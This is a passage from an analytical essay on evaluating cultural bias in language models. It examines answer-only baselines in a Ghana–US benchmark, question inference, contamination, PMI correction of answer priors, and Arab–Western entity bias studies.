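Here "appeal" is whatever makes the model favour an answer when there is no question. The answer-only format measures the first bracket, which is close to zero on average. On this account, the models' entire shift towards US answers comes from the second bracket. But that bracket includes both what the model assumes about how children save and how well the answer's wording fits the question's, and the control can't separate the two. Real models also may not follow this sum, and any interaction between the brackets would make the control harder to interpret.

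The researchers' editing offers some protection, because including part of the question in every answer should stop any one answer from winning just by repeating the question's words. It wouldn't remove looser associations, like the one between "camera" and "crying", which could come from several places, including the existing benchmarks that supplied most of the questions.

Acquaye and colleagues also cite the fact that the models picked fewer distractors once they saw the question, which they suggest could mean the test has few confounding artefacts. This is weak evidence, because a model that only associated words, without understanding the question, would also pick fewer distractors. For example, the distractors "wishing well" and "asanka" fit poorly with the question's words "kid", "coins" and "room".

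A defender of the control could reply that word associations are cultural. If the model associates "kid" and "coins" with the piggy bank because it was trained on a lot of American text, that association is the bias the researchers were looking for. The researchers suggest that the lean probably comes from the large share of US data in training.

This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. A model that consistently assumes children keep coins in piggy banks should favour the piggy bank however the question is phrased. A model that responds to particular words might stop favouring it if the tester wrote "child" and "change" instead. Both models would give American answers to some users, but only the first has anything like a stable cultural preference.

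### What a successful baseline would have shown

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model must be using a shortcut because one exists. Gururangan and colleagues came close to making it. They divided the SNLI test into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. Three leading systems that saw both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on giveaways in the hypothesis.

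Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, think this is too hasty. They compare it to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat when the information needed to do the task properly is missing, but may still do it properly when all the information is available.

To find out which way models do it, the two researchers picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these were the most likely to contain a giveaway. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walked the ox through a green field, contradicted it. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara.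 A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits to SNLI examples and tested RoBERTa-base, one of the two small models in the Ghana–US study. It got about 73% of them right, averaged over the six possible changes of label. Its score was 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment and between 76% and 90% for the other five changes. On another 300 edits, for a related task with two possible labels, it scored about 75%. The word-counting model, which saw the same edited text, scored 16% and 24% on the two sets. So RoBERTa was mostly using the premise, even though its training data was full of giveaways. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it ignores the rest of the input.

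Their result doesn't hold for every dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with unrelated ones and counted how often models correctly changed their answers. On a small inference dataset called RTE, fine-tuned models did so at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, they did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so some models often kept their answer even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

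Recent models can exploit giveaways in test items, but can also do well without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on two sets of new inference items, one in MultiNLI's style and one written to avoid the best-known giveaways. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the first set and 37% to 57% on the second. With the nouns left in, they got at least 93% of the second set right.

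In the Ghana–US study, a US lean in the answer-only format wouldn't have shown whether wording caused a US lead with the question, either. RoBERTa-base, the exception to the even split, leaned toward the US without the question and had a larger US lead with it. That doesn't show that wording caused the larger lead, because the model may weigh the answers quite differently when the question is included. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not whether models use it.

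The better test is to change the question and keep the answers, as the Ghana–US study did with its cultural markers. Llama3-70B changed many of its picks when the marker changed, so it was clearly responding to the question. This doesn't explain why it picked the US answer so often when there was no marker.

### How much the even split rules out

The control rules out one explanation fairly well for Llama3-70B, which is that the model has a general bias against the way the Ghanaian answers are written. With 175 items, the 95% range for its answer-only US share runs from about 42% to 58%, while its US share with the question was 74.5%. Even an answer-only share of 58% would account for only about a third of the lean above 50%.

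An even split could also come from guessing. Elazar and colleagues warn against running a model on part of its usual input and treating the result as evidence of what it normally relies on, because the model may only be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis saw a strong reaction of this kind when they removed the nouns from MultiNLI items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the items, up from 52%. A model that defaulted to one letter when given only the answers could produce an even split without comparing them.

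The distractor rates limit how many picks can be fallbacks. If fallback picks are spread evenly over the four kinds of answer, half of them land on distractors, so fallbacks can make up at most twice the distractor rate. For Llama3-70B, that is about a third of picks, and removing them would still leave an almost exactly even split. For Llama2-7B, the limit is 90%, so its result is of very little use as a control.

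The word "generally" also matters because a total can be even when individual items show strong leans that cancel out. Wording may make a model less likely to choose some Ghanaian answers and more likely to choose others, and the published totals would look the same as if wording had no effect.

The control can't test the remaining factor, the fit between question and answer. A tester could do so by rewording each unspecified question several ways without changing its meaning, while keeping the four answers fixed. If the US lead remained under every rewording, a chance match between words would be an unlikely explanation. AMAMMERε has only one unspecified version of each question, so its results can't show whether the lead would remain.

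## The view that models infer the missing question

Even when a prompt leaves out the question, the answer options carry information about it. One item on a school science test has four options: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Most people would guess that the question is about rubbish and pick the apple core. The real question asked which would decay fastest. When Balepur and colleagues gave the model Mixtral only the options, it guessed that the question was which was most likely to be biodegradable, and it also picked the apple core.

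If models also infer the missing question in cultural tests, then in the answer-only format each model responds to its own inferred question, which the tester never sees. The even split between Ghanaian and US answers would then depend on those questions, so it would be a poor neutral baseline.

### Four explanations for success without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, the first full test of this idea, Balepur and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks. The models were Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2. The benchmarks were ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, which also had no questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, by as much as 33 points for Llama 2 on HellaSwag.

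One possible explanation is that the models memorised the test during training. To check this, the researchers wrote three prompts that a model could answer only by remembering the correct letter. The first gave the question and printed the correct answer next to all four letters, the second left the options blank, and the third had no options at all. The models beat the baseline in only one of these runs, and only slightly.

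Another is that some answers look right or wrong by themselves. A model might distrust any statement containing "always", for example. To measure this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted the replies into a score comparable with ordinary accuracy:

- 1 ÷ k if the model accepted k options and the correct one was among them;
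- 0 if it accepted only wrong options;
- 0.25 if it rejected everything, which counts as a guess.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. HellaSwag was less clear, because Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. (The researchers left Falcon out because it could hardly do the true-or-false task.)

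Comparing options can be shallow. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model might pick the even one just because it stands out. The comparison can also involve working out the missing question, which the researchers tested with a two-step prompt. The model first sees the options and writes a question to go with them. It then receives its own question with the same options and picks an answer.

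The model could ignore the question it inferred and answer from the options alone in the second step. As a control, the researchers replaced the inferred question with a random one from the same benchmark. Accuracy was lower with the random question in 11 of 12 cases, so the inferred questions contained useful information. The comparison probably overstates their usefulness a little, because a random question can mislead a model.

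Writing a question first gave about the same accuracy as the plain answer-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. Perhaps models already infer a question silently when they see only the answer options. If so, the two methods should succeed and fail on the same items. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.32, which is above chance but limited. Some of the overlap may be unrelated to inference, since an item whose wording gives away the answer would be easy under both methods.

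The researchers also read the questions that Llama 2 had inferred on ARC. For 50 items that it had answered correctly, 43 of the inferred questions had an answer among the options. Of those 43, 42% had the same meaning as the original question, by the fairly generous standard of testing the same knowledge. Among the items that Llama 2 got wrong, none of the answerable inferred questions matched the originals.

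A random sample of 100 items gives a better idea of how often inference works, because it includes failures. Llama 2 recovered the original question for 28 items, wrote a different question that the options could answer for 57, and wrote one that they couldn't answer for 15. A human answered Llama 2's questions using Google. These answers were correct for the original items 100% of the time when the questions matched, but only 29.3% of the time when Llama 2 had written a different answerable question, compared with 25% for guessing. Almost all the benefit of inferring a question therefore came from the 28 items where Llama 2 recovered the original.

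### What models write when the question is missing

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model–benchmark pairs when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they didn't. Longer reasoning added very little without the question, so the models may use much the same methods whether or not they write them down.

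The researchers then sorted 180 ARC traces by strategy. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, and half ended in a correct answer.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Notices that "need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rejects a food chain in which rabbits eat mice |
| Finding patterns | Observes that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
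| Inferring the question | Decides that the question is about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Picks 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

A few traces fell into a sixth group, where the reasoning didn't support the answer.

When a trace stated a question, the researchers checked it against the original. On ARC, the two questions matched in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

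Some of this difference would exist even if inference played no part in the choice, so it is weaker evidence for question inference than it looks. A model might pick the apple core because it is the only food on the list, and then write a question to suit. A question written to fit the right answer will match the original far more often than one written to fit a wrong answer. The researchers also found that traces with an attempt to infer the question were no more likely to end in a correct answer than traces without one.

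The researchers checked whether the traces were informative. GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. They also altered 42 items, for instance by duplicating the correct option or replacing it with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks make it unlikely that the traces are unrelated to the answers, but they can't establish that the stated reasoning produced the answers, and the researchers themselves treat traces as "soft evidence". The prompt also told the models that the question was missing and that they should use "any strategy necessary". Those instructions encourage guessing the question more than a simple request to choose an option would.

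*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of analysis. Three models answer each item from the options alone and infer the missing question, and another model judges whether the inferred question matches the original. The toolkit flags an item for a shortcut only if the models pick the right answer but infer the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly from the options, but the toolkit flagged only 6%.

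The low figure may understate the problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the options from half of a later, two-option version of TruthfulQA. The model then got 83% of the other half right without seeing any questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers in that version evidently share features that a model can learn. If the original version has similar cues, a model could pick an answer from them and still state a matching question, and *BenchMarker* would not flag the item.

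### Contamination as a rival explanation

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, instead attribute most answer-only success to contamination, the presence of test items in the models' training data. They tested 17 models on six benchmarks, three of which were also in the 2024 study.

Cao and colleagues first shuffled the options. This made almost no difference (average accuracy on ARC went from 38.4% to 38.2%), so the models weren't relying on position. Next they kept each correct answer but replaced the wrong ones with wrong answers from other items. Accuracy fell sharply, for example from 48.8% to 35.3% for Qwen2-72B on MMLU. They suggest that the models had memorised particular combinations of options.

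But the same fall would also be expected if models infer the missing question. An apple core listed with a glass bottle, a metal can and a plastic bottle suggests a question about decay, while one listed with three unrelated wrong answers doesn't suggest much. The experiment shows that the other options matter, but not whether models use them to remember the item or to work out the question.

The researchers then contaminated some models on purpose. The more test items they trained a model on, the better it did without the questions, with correlations above 0.9. This shows that contamination can produce answer-only success, but not that it was the cause in the original 17 models, whose training data nobody outside the developers can fully inspect.

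In their best experiment, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 15 MMLU subjects and tested it on those and on 15 others, which served as a control group. Answer-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. The model had not trained on the items in the control group, so memorising items can't easily explain the rise of almost 9 points there, although Cao and colleagues emphasise how much larger the rise was on the trained subjects. In a similar experiment on a Chinese benchmark, accuracy on the control group rose by only 2.4 points. Chandak and colleagues also found that training on options alone helps with new items. Their model reached 39% on unseen MMLU items, where guessing gives 25%.

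The 2024 study found no good evidence of memorisation, probably mainly because the two teams looked for different kinds of memory. The prompts that Balepur and colleagues used could detect only a remembered letter. The shuffling experiment suggests that letters hardly matter, so the 2024 tests would have missed a model that had memorised the wording of the options. Cao and colleagues considered position, popular answers and contamination as causes, but never asked their models to infer a question. They also scored models by the probability of each reply and left out chat models, which sometimes refuse to answer when there is no question.

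Both explanations can be true of the same item, since a model trained on an item may "infer" its question partly from memory. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their 2025 traces, although none of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word. They detected 47% of the TruthfulQA items online.

Contamination matters much less for the Ghana–US test. Most of its questions came from older benchmarks, but volunteers wrote new answers, so the models of 2023 and 2024 are very unlikely to have seen these combinations of options. The dataset is now public, so contamination would be a more serious concern if the test were rerun on a newer model.

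### Whether inference fits the even split

No published study appears to have collected the questions that models infer on a cultural test. The account below is therefore an inference from exam results and the percentages that Acquaye and colleagues published.

Llama3-70B picked the culture-correct answer 83% of the time without the question, compared with 50% for guessing, so it must have got some information from the list of answers. The researchers may have made this easier by editing relevant parts of the question into all the answers, because those parts remain when the question is removed. Even without such editing, some lists reveal their topic. The options in the Bronya item mention a Christmas tree, the North Pole and cookies for Santa, so most readers could tell that it is about Christmas without seeing the question.

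But if Llama3-70B had inferred the real question, it should have answered as it did when it saw the real question, and its US share would have been near 74.5%. It was 49.9%. Suppose the model recovered the neutral question on some items and split evenly on the rest. The 95% range for its answer-only US share goes up to about 58%, so the proportion of recovered questions could be at most:

(58 − 50) ÷ (74.5 − 50) = 0.33

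So Llama3-70B could have recovered the neutral question on a minority of the items, but not on most of them unless something else made it favour Ghanaian answers. If it recovered the question as often as Llama 2 did on ARC (28%), its expected US share would be 57%, just inside the range.

Something else could indeed have pulled it towards Ghana. Words like "susu" and "asanka" might lead a model to infer a question with a Ghanaian setting, such as where a child in Accra keeps coins. Llama3-70B had a US share of about 35.5% on the questions with a Ghanaian marker. If a proportion *w* of its inferred questions were set in Ghana and the rest were neutral, the even split would require:

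35.5*w* + 74.5(1 − *w*) = 49.9, so *w* = 0.63

That is possible, but it seems unlikely when half the answers in the lists are American. The Bronya options would more likely suggest an American Christmas. The results for the other models make the explanation harder to believe. The same calculation gives 63% for Llama2-70B, 69% for Gemma-7B and about 90% for both Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. It has no solution for Llama2-7B, whose US share was lower in the answer-only format than on the Ghanaian questions. These estimates are rough because the margins of error are wide, but each model would have needed a different mixture of Ghanaian and neutral questions, and every mixture would have had to produce a US share near 50%.

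A simpler explanation is that the models rejected the answers that looked odd and had no good reason to choose between the other two. The distractors were the answers that volunteers rated worst, so many of them should be easy to reject. Taking the family to the North Pole is a strange suggestion whatever the question was. To reach 83%, a model would need to reject both distractors on two-thirds of the items and guess on the rest:

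⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 50% = 83%

The pattern across models fits this quite well. The rate of culture-correct picks ranges from 55% in Llama2-7B to 83% in Llama3-70B, but the US share stays between 45% and 50% in all six large models. Better models seem to spot bad answers more reliably without clearly favoring either country. If they had mainly improved at recovering neutral questions, their US share should also have risen noticeably.

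Rejecting an odd answer often requires inferring something about the topic. To reject the asanka, a model must detect that the other items on the list can hold coins, and that already partly infers the question. The models may well have inferred topics without inferring full questions. Rejection also doesn't explain why a model would then treat "a susu box" and "a piggy bank" equally, when the second phrase is much more familiar in English.

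The prompts probably also discouraged models from inferring the full question. Acquaye and colleagues gave no solved examples, and their published prompts ask for the best answer straight away. In the 2024 exam study, Balepur and colleagues found that models did consistently worse when they had to infer a question and answer it in one step rather than two. On present evidence, the Ghana–US result more likely came from models using a rough sense of the topic to reject odd answers. Recovering the actual question probably played a small part at most.

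### A test that could tell the explanations apart

A researcher could settle much of this by collecting the questions that models infer. For each of the 175 items, the model would see the four answers and write the question they most likely belong to. It should do this in a separate run from the one in which it picks an answer, so that it can't write a question to fit its pick. Collecting several questions per item would be better than collecting one, because the answers alone may lead the model to write a Ghanaian question on one run and a neutral one on the next.

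People from both countries would then label each question as Ghanaian, American or neither, and judge whether it matches the original, without knowing what the model picked. An automatic judge would be cheaper but riskier. The best one Balepur and colleagues tested agreed with human judgements on 82% of items sampled from 12 benchmarks, and they did not test it on cultural settings.

Finally, the model would choose among the same four answers to each item with the question it inferred for that item, with a random question from another item, and with the original neutral question. The random question is meant to show how much the model's choices change when it receives any question at all.

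If inferred Ghanaian settings explain the even split, most of the questions Llama3-70B infers should be about Ghana, and its US share should stay near 50% when it answers them. Its picks on individual items should also match its answer-only picks much more often than they do with the random questions. If the model was only rejecting odd answers, many of its inferred questions should be vague or neutral, and answering the neutral ones should produce a US lead that was absent when it saw only the answers.

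The view can also be tested on newer models. If a 2026 model usually infers the neutral question from the answers, and still favors American answers when it sees the question, it should also favor them without the question, rather than splitting evenly as earlier models did.

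## The view that answer wording must be separated from cultural preference

A model might favour "a piggy bank" over "a susu box" only because the wording is more familiar, regardless of what it has learned about how children save. On one view, this shouldn't count as a cultural preference, so testers should measure the answer prior (the probability of the wording without the question) and remove its effect.

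*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known argument for separating answer wording from cultural preference. A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, so different names for the same thing compete for probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test lists "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability. The model's knowledge of population hasn't changed, but the test now uses a rare name for the right answer. "A susu box" could rank below another answer for the same reason if a model split its probability among "a money box", "a savings box" and other names that the test doesn't list.

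### How a question changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*:

P(a | q) = P(a) × P(q | a) ÷ P(q)

Here P(a) is the answer prior, and P(q | a) is how well the answer predicts the question. Now write the same equation for a second answer, *b*, and divide the first equation by the second. P(q) cancels, because both answers belong to the same question:

P(a | q) ÷ P(b | q) = [P(a) ÷ P(b)] × [P(q | a) ÷ P(q | b)]

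The odds of *a* over *b* with the question are therefore the odds without it, multiplied by how many times more likely the question is given *a* than given *b*. Common wording in *a* raises the first factor, and the question contributes the second.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures that contribution for one answer at a time:

PMI(a, q) = log [P(a | q) ÷ P(a)]

PMI is positive if the question makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The choice between raw probability and PMI can reverse a result, as these invented figures for the coin item show:

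| | "a piggy bank" | "a susu box" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the question | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability with the question | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second figure ÷ first | 40 | 100 |

Raw scoring favours the piggy bank by 4 to 1. But the question makes the piggy bank 40 times as likely and the susu box 100 times as likely, so the corrected score favours the susu box by 100 to 40. In the odds equation, the question multiplies the piggy bank's initial advantage of 10 to 1 by 0.4, which leaves 4 to 1.

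The prior is hard to measure in practice. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(a) varied wildly, because training doesn't prepare a model to judge a short phrase with nothing before it. They replaced P(a) with the probability of the answer after a short string typical of the task. For CommonsenseQA, the string was "? the answer is:". They call the result *domain-conditional PMI*:

domain-conditional PMI = log [P(a | q) ÷ P(a | domain string)]

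The choice of string matters a great deal for a cultural test. A prior measured after "the answer is:" mostly reflects how common the wording is as an answer. A prior measured after "Children keep their coins in" would also include the association between children's savings and piggy banks, so dividing by it would remove what the tester wanted to measure.

### What the correction achieved on GPT-2 and GPT-3

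Holtzman and colleagues tried several scoring methods on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, without showing the models a list of options. Domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the test sets, depending on model size. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%, and on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The correction also lowered accuracy sharply in some cases. On ARC's easier questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 73.5% with raw probability and 63.3% with the correction. The researchers noticed that many of the right answers there were stock phrases, such as a standard description of how clouds form. If right answers tend to use common wording, the prior is useful evidence, and removing it lowers accuracy.

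Their explanation for the gains is also less certain than the gains. To remove competition between wordings, they reversed the items in a test of cause and effect, so that each model always scored the same closing phrase after different openings. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw scoring, this change should have raised it. Accuracy rose in only four of the eight models, and in the largest it fell slightly, from 85.2% to 83.6%. With the correction, that model scored 89.2% on the original items, so the correction probably did something besides cancel competition.

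### Whether it suits instruction-tuned models

All of this concerned models trained only to predict text. The six large models in the Ghana–US study were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests, and they chose answers from a displayed list. The evidence is against applying the correction to instruction-tuned models tested this way.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, with and without the answer options in the prompt. Correcting scores with PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options. When the prompt included them, the correction generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, sometimes by a lot. The researchers advise including the options in prompts for instruction-tuned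 models and leaving the scores uncorrected.

Both models are several years old, and no newer study appears to have repeated the comparison on instruction-tuned models. Later work on scoring has mostly used base models, which have no instruction tuning, and it doesn't make PMI look like a safe default either. In *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, PMI gave the highest accuracy for two-thirds of the models on one test and for none of them on another. Qian and colleagues compared PMI with dividing the log probability by the number of characters and with making no adjustment, and they slightly preferred dividing by characters. PMI was better than the alternatives at separating scores from chance 66% of the time in their models with 2 billion parameters, and 17% of the time in three models with 7 to 9 billion.

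Some researchers now choose a scoring method for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI for CommonsenseQA but adjusts only for length on PIQA and Social IQa. These three benchmarks supplied most of the questions for AMAMMERε. Applying the same practice to the Ghana–US items would remove the answer prior from some and leave it in the rest, depending on which benchmark each question came from.

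There is a more basic problem with using any of these results to justify a correction for cultural preference. They all come from tests of whether a scoring method finds the right answer (or how well it tracks progress in training), and a question that doesn't specify a culture has no single right answer. Questions that do specify one can be used to check the correction. A tester could score "a piggy bank" and "a susu box" for the versions with pennies and pesewas, and see whether the culture-correct answer comes out ahead more often with corrected scores than with raw ones. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the corrected scores on the version with coins.

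### Which figure is the bias

In the invented example, the raw score shows a 4 to 1 preference for the American answer, while the corrected score shows a 2.5 to 1 preference for the Ghanaian one, the susu box. A parent in Accra who asks a chatbot where to keep a child's coins gets an answer based on the raw preference, even though the question raised the probability of the susu box more in relative terms. If the concern is how models affect users, then the raw preference is the bias, and a corrected score could hide it.

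Unlike the uncorrected score, the corrected score measures whether the model connects the situation with one culture's answer more strongly than the wording alone would predict. Some bias researchers want to measure this kind of association. *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (2021) explains the approach with the sentence "[MASK] is a nurse", where the model fills the blank. It divides the probability of "he" or "she" in the blank by the probability of the same word when "nurse" is masked too. The result measures how strongly the model associates the pronoun with the job, rather than how often it would produce the pronoun.

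But "a susu box" has a low prior partly because the training data contains relatively little writing about Ghanaian life, which is one of the main reasons to expect a cultural bias. Removing the whole prior also removes the effect of that shortage. The case for correction is much stronger where a phrase is rare because the thing usually goes by another name, as with "U.S. of A.", since a model could know what Ghanaian children use and call it something else. A prior combines both effects in one number, with no way to separate them.

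The correction can also go too far. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low PMI score. For example, "a piggy bank" might be a good answer to questions about savings, presents, pottery and things that children smash. Each of those uses raises its prior probability, which lowers its PMI score when the question is about coins.

Rare wording can cause the opposite error, because dividing by a very small prior can make a score too high. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) describes trying this correction in a test of stereotypes about nationalities. The researchers abandoned it, partly because models estimate the probability of rare words poorly and tiny denominators made some scores enormous. The same problem could affect the coin example. If the true prior for "a susu box" were 0.0003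 rather than 0.0001, its corrected score would be 33, below the piggy bank's 40.

A tester could compromise by removing only part of the prior. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which scores possible medical diagnoses, multiplies the prior term by an adjustable weight, α. A weight of 0 leaves the score uncorrected and a weight of 1 removes the prior completely. Ignoring that method's adjustment for length, the odds in the coin example become:

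4 ÷ 10^α

The two answers tie when α is about 0.6. In medicine, a researcher can choose the weight that gives the most accurate diagnoses. Cultural preferences have no comparable measure of accuracy, so the choice of weight would decide which country the model "prefers". It seems better to report the raw preference as the result and the prior as a possible explanation for it.

### Applying the odds to Llama3-70B

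The published percentages allow a rough version of this calculation. Llama3-70B's odds of picking the US answer over the Ghanaian one were about 1.0 without the question and 2.9 with it. Because the odds without the question were about even, dividing by them leaves the US preference at about 2.9 to 1.

Taken at face value, this supports Acquaye and colleagues' argument that wording doesn't explain the US lead. But picks from a list are only a rough stand-in for string probabilities, for several reasons.

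Listing the answer options changes their probabilities. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, models given neither the question nor the options put almost none of their probability on the answers to MMLU questions. Displaying the options without the question raised the average to 67%. A model can copy wording from a displayed list, so "a susu box" may lose much of its disadvantage. The odds equation still holds if every term includes the list, but then the starting odds are no longer the answer prior.

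Pooling also distorts the calculation. In an invented example, a test has two items. Without the question, the US answer has odds of 4 to 1 on the first and 1 to 4 on the second, so the pooled odds are even. Adding the question multiplies the US odds by 4 on both items, to 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, or US shares of 94% and 50%. The pooled share is then 72%, or odds of 2.6 to 1, so the pooled odds have grown by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4. The low temperature distorts the odds further.

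Even with perfect string probabilities, the correction would remove only the effect of the answer's familiarity. Any association between the answer and the words of the question, such as between "piggy bank" and "coins", would remain in the second bracket of the odds equation.

A better test would use an open-weight model, because researchers can read its probabilities directly. They would compute the prior of every culture-correct answer in AMAMMERε and check, for each item, whether the model picks the answer with the higher prior from the list. If familiar wording matters, the US lead should shrink or vanish on items where the Ghanaian answer has the higher prior. Many of the answers are ordinary English phrases like "plenty of food, drinks and games", so there may be enough such items for this test.

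### Arab and Western entities

The largest body of evidence on cultural preference in string probabilities comes from Arabic. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,368 Arab and Western (European and North American) entities of eight types, including names, foods, drinks, clothes and places of worship. They also took 628 prompts from Arabic posts on Twitter/X and replaced the entity in each with a blank. In 250, the context suits only an Arab entity, as in a sentence about the writer's Arab cooking. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about the worst thing the writer has ever eaten.

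Their Cultural Bias Score pairs every Arab entity in a sample with every Western one and counts how often the Western one is more probable in the blank:

Cultural Bias Score = pairs in which P(Western entity | prompt) > P(Arab entity | prompt) ÷ all pairs

A model with no lean would score 50% on neutral prompts. On the Arab-context prompts, an ideal model would score close to 0%. These are the averages over all entity types for some of the models:

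| Model | Neutral prompts | Arab-context prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| AceGPT | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| XLM-R (large) | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| JAIS | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| AraGPT2 (large) | 46.1% | 45.5% |

Context made strikingly little difference. Naous and colleagues write that models default to Western culture in neutral contexts, but that describes BLOOM and GPT-3.5 much better than JAIS or AraGPT2, whose neutral scores are close to even. The failure to adapt to Arab contexts is much more general, since no model they scored averaged below 45% on the Arab-context prompts.

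This is roughly what one would expect if answer priors dominated the comparison. But the score counts only which entity wins, not by how much. In the invented coin example, the question raises the probability of "susu box" far more than that of "piggy bank", yet the score would still record a Western win. An Arab context might also make Arab dishes much more probable without lifting them above lasagne. The Arab-context prompts differ from the neutral ones in more than the cultural cue, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the cue's effect. Dividing each entity's probability by its probability in a matched neutral sentence would show whether the context affected the models' probabilities at all.

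Naous and colleagues also looked for the source of the lean by training simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the highest bias score, followed by those trained on international news and on general web pages. The models trained on local news and Twitter/X had the lowest scores. All six collections are in Arabic, so the difference comes largely from what people write about, which supports the argument that a prior carries cultural information. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of frequency when they asked the model OLMo-7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model tended to name items that were extremely common in its training data, whichever culture they asked about.

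Models don't always handle frequent entities better, though. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu built a larger set of 58,086 entities in Arabic and English. In one test, models had to extract an entity from a passage. Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western places in the Arabic passages but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%. Models did worst on very rare Arab entities and on some of the most frequent ones, which occur more than a million times in a large web collection.

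Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words, which explains the second group. The Arabic name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while "lasagne" has only one meaning in Arabic. Among the most frequent Arab places, large models found barely 70% of those whose names had another meaning, and most models found nearly 90% of the others. Arabic also shares its script with other languages, which adds to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight".

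This is a serious problem for dividing by the prior. The probability of the string "makloube" in Arabic includes all the times it means "flipped". Dividing by it would penalise the Arab dish because its name is also an ordinary word, while lasagne would face no such penalty. A correction meant to remove an unfair advantage for Western answers could therefore increase it.

*Camellia* (2025) extended the method from Arabic to nine Asian languages and six Asian cultures. It found that current models, like older ones, adapted poorly to the local culture.

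### How much perplexity explains

If models mostly pick whichever answer reads as more familiar, string probability should predict which answers they pick from a list. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using languages rather than cultures. They gave models exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, often written in different languages. They asked which answer was better and told the models to ignore the language. Most models still leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English.

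The researchers then asked whether *perplexity* could account for the lean. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text, on average per token:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A lower perplexity means a more expected text. Suppose that "a piggy bank" has three tokens and "a susu box" has four. With the invented probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 from the coin example, their perplexities are 2.9 and 3.2. The 4 to 1 gap in probability almost disappears because perplexity averages per token, which avoids penalizing the longer phrase just for its length.

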